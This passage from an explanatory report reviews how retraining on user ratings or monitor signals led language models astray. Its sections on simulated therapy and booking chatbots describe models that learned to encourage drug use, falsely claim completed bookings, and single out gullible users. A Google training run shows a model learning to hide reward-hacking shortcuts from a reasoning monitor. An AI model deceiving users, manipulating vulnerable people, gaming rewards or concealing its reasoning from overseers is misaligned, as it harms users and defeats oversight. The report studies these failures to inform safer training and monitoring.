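
- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
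- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

Because of its earlier safety training, Llama at first almost always behaved well in these settings, except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued.

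At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most therapy users reward sound advice and a small minority reward encouragement. Even when that minority was just 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved properly with everyone else. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not call users gullible.

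The reward explains why so few susceptible users were needed. The model would have lost thumbs-ups from the other 98% if it had encouraged everybody, so it scored highest by identifying the susceptible users and encouraging only them. The reward for encouraging one such user is the same whether they make up 2% of the total or half of it. A smaller share affects training only by providing fewer examples to learn from, but it also makes the behavior harder to detect. At 2%, a tester who tried the model as 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible user at all.

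### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. Even at up to 75% of the training data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. It did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those with harmful answers before training. The researchers tried filters based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and a fourth version that used the removed answers as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began steering users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings,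 the filter removed many of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained.

The public tests often showed no change after the harmful training, even without added safety data. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Their prompts lacked the cues that set off the bad behaviour. An AI judge reading answers to prompts like those used in training could recognise the blatant harm in the therapy and political settings, but it often missed the subtler steering. The bank's release gate should therefore include prompts from the customer groups whose ratings are least reliable, and people should read some of the answers.

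These results come from simulations. Language models wrote the users' backgrounds and generated their ratings, and the researchers decided which users were susceptible. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit such users if they exist and the model can identify them. It is not known how many real users behave this way.

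The paper also contains an argument for expert judges. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, so using experts doesn't rule out manipulation. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which RLHF taught models to convince human judges of wrong answers.

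Later evidence supports the general direction of the simulation's results. Real users' ratings contributed to flattery in the GPT-4o update, which reached a widely used product, and training on heart reactions led Meta's model to add needless goodbyes. Both faults were milder than those in the simulation, and neither company reported that its model had picked out vulnerable people.

When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private before answering, the models nearly always defended the harmful answer as good for the user. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, discusses a later study of this effect in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He says that the further the training reward moves from a model's stated values, the more the model rationalises, and the better its reasoning gets at fooling a monitor that reads it.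 So a company can't rely on reading the reasoning to find out that its user signals have gone wrong.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises its tests and returns the expected results.

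Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

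These figures measure different things, and the 61% is easy to misread. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If the total rose by the same 26% as the signs in the solutions, the model took 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

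In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although the comparison covers only two runs. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier produced the same effect on purpose by penalising a model for writing that it intended to cheat.

The mechanism doesn't require a model that wants to deceive anyone. If a shortcut gains g points, the penalty is c points and the grader notices the shortcut with probability d, then

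expected gain from the shortcut = g − c × d

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, a shortcut has an expected gain of −0.8 if the grader notices it 90% of the time, but +0.4 if the grader notices it 30% of the time. Training can therefore raise the score by making shortcuts either rarer or harder to notice, and we can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

This is a danger for any loop that feeds detected failures back into training. Suppose the bank penalises every answer that its triage model flags as a loan offer. The assistant may stop suggesting loans, or it may learn to write "there are ways to spread the cost", which the triage model does not flag. The number of flags would fall in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the bank could use a second triage model that it never uses in training and have officers keep reading unflagged conversations.

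The lesson applies less to ordinary chat answers than to hidden reasoning. A customer has to be able to recognise a loan offer, so an expert usually can too. But a claim to have made a booking looks the same whether or not it is true, so someone has to check the booking system. For assistants that carry out tasks, reviewers need the record of what the software did as well as the conversation.

Google now tries to separate detection from training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's statement that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google instead uses the monitors' findings to harden the training tasks, presumably by, for example, closing the loophole that made a shortcut possible. Cursor did something similar when it changed its reward so that the model no longer benefited from broken tool requests.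 If a faulty task makes cheating worthwhile, repairing the task removes the gain g, so training no longer rewards the cheating that the model might otherwise learn to hide.

Companies penalise failures they detect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a language model that judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly. Whether this encourages the model being trained to conceal such behaviour depends partly on whether the judge sees the reasoning or only the result, which the card doesn't specify. Google DeepMind's alignment team, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), sees tentative agreement across the industry that written reasoning is worth preserving as a source of evidence. Mowshowitz thinks that current training practices have not seriously damaged this evidence so far, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons, possibly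 including indirect pressure from training on the answers.

### Repairing ChatGPT's answers to people in distress

In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This change in use was an example of input drift. On 3 October 2025, the company updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

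OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company revise ChatGPT's responses over several months. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and graded ChatGPT's answers, and advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and had outside experts review its definitions. It made the Model Spec more explicit, stating for instance that the model should avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. It then retrained the model and changed parts of the product.

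This is the closest published case to the expert-led loop that vendors recommend. It isn't a test of preference pairs, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the experts' work into training data. The company measured the result in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Bad answers, graded by experts (against GPT-4o) | Bad answers in production traffic (OpenAI's estimate) | Good answers in automated tests (August to October GPT-5) |
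|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −39% | −65% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −52% | −65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | −42% | about −80% | 50% to 97% |

A bad answer here is one that falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, which covers much more than dangerous advice.

The automated tests show the largest gains and call for the most caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all difficult prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. The improvement on self-harm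 is smaller but probably more informative, since the company already had tests for that subject.

The production figures describe real use, but the relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its detection also flags harmless messages. The same guides defined a good answer in both training and measurement, so an error in a guide would not show up as a failure. Retraining may also not account for all of the improvement. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced that OpenAI would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to added safeguards as well as the improved model.

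The experts graded more than 1,800 answers, and any two of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71–77% of the time, about as often as the doctors in the HealthBench data. If two experts each misjudge 15% of answers at random, they will agree 74.5% of the time, near the middle of this range. Such errors make an improvement look smaller. If the true share of bad answers fell from 40% to 20%, these experts would report a fall from 43% to 29%, or about a third instead of a half. Random disagreement is therefore unlikely to have produced the gains. Shared bias could have produced them, particularly if the experts knew which model had written each answer. OpenAI does not say in its post whether they did.

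The experts' verdicts are the best evidence that answers improved, but the experts compared the October model with GPT-4o. Some of the gain may already have been present in the August version of GPT-5, so their figures can't isolate the effect of the October retraining. The production estimate does compare August with October, but it relies on OpenAI's own detection and grading.

Kirgis and colleagues measured an improvement in GPT-5 between August and October 2025, which fits the timing of OpenAI's update. But they tested the API version, which may not have been the one in ChatGPT, so the timing is at most weak evidence that the update caused the improvement.

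The update made the model slightly worse in some other areas. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, while the scores for the other twelve kinds of forbidden content rose.

THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable as a chat went on. In October, the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. It was still working on the problem in May 2026, when it described using "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without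 the summaries. This later work suggests that one round of retraining was not enough, and that part of the remedy was to change the information the model received.

The repair mattered because even a small percentage of users can be many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April, that would be 750,000 people.

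### How visible the harm was

| Case | Who judged | What training rewarded | When the harm became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users, alongside OpenAI's primary reward | Thumbs ratings and other qualities | Two days after the full release |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Thumbs ratings | When the researchers examined it; public tests often missed it |
| Google's training run | A grader that could see the reasoning | Success without visible shortcuts | In a later analysis of the run |
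| ChatGPT's sensitive conversations | More than 170 clinicians | Answers that fitted OpenAI's guides | Before the repair began |

OpenAI noticed the April fault quickly because GPT-4o flattered many people at once and they could all see it. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, the averages OpenAI was watching might hardly have moved. In Google's run, the penalty made the evidence less visible. Frequent updates are safest when faults are the kind that users or testers will soon notice. When faults are harder to notice, a five-hour cycle like Cursor's could put many new versions into use before anyone found the first bad one.

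The repair began with people defining a good answer and building tests for it, which the April update had lacked. This suggests that expert judgement works better than thumbs ratings, but the two OpenAI cases do not prove it because they involved different models and aims, and by October the company had already been through one public failure.

Cases like these can show that a failure is possible and, when someone has run a comparison, how it happens. Google's second run and the simulated thumbs ratings provide such comparisons. OpenAI's account of April gives a likely explanation but no comparison. Together with version 12 of Meta's character model, these cases show that retraining on production traffic is not enough by itself to keep a model aligned.

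These case reports can't show how often retraining goes wrong. If the April update was one of the five major updates to GPT-4o, one in five had a failure serious enough for a public rollback. With so few updates, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. This estimate also assumes that someone noticed every such failure and that OpenAI disclosed it. Successful repairs are likely to be overreported, because a company has more reason to publish a repair that worked than one that did nothing.

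Cheating rates also change as models change. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's 36.4% comes from one small run with a faulty penalty and can't be used to estimate their rates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework, developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring which training pressures make an unwanted trait more common. That could help explain individual failures. To show how common such failures are, companies would have to publish results from the same tests for every retrained version, including those they never released.
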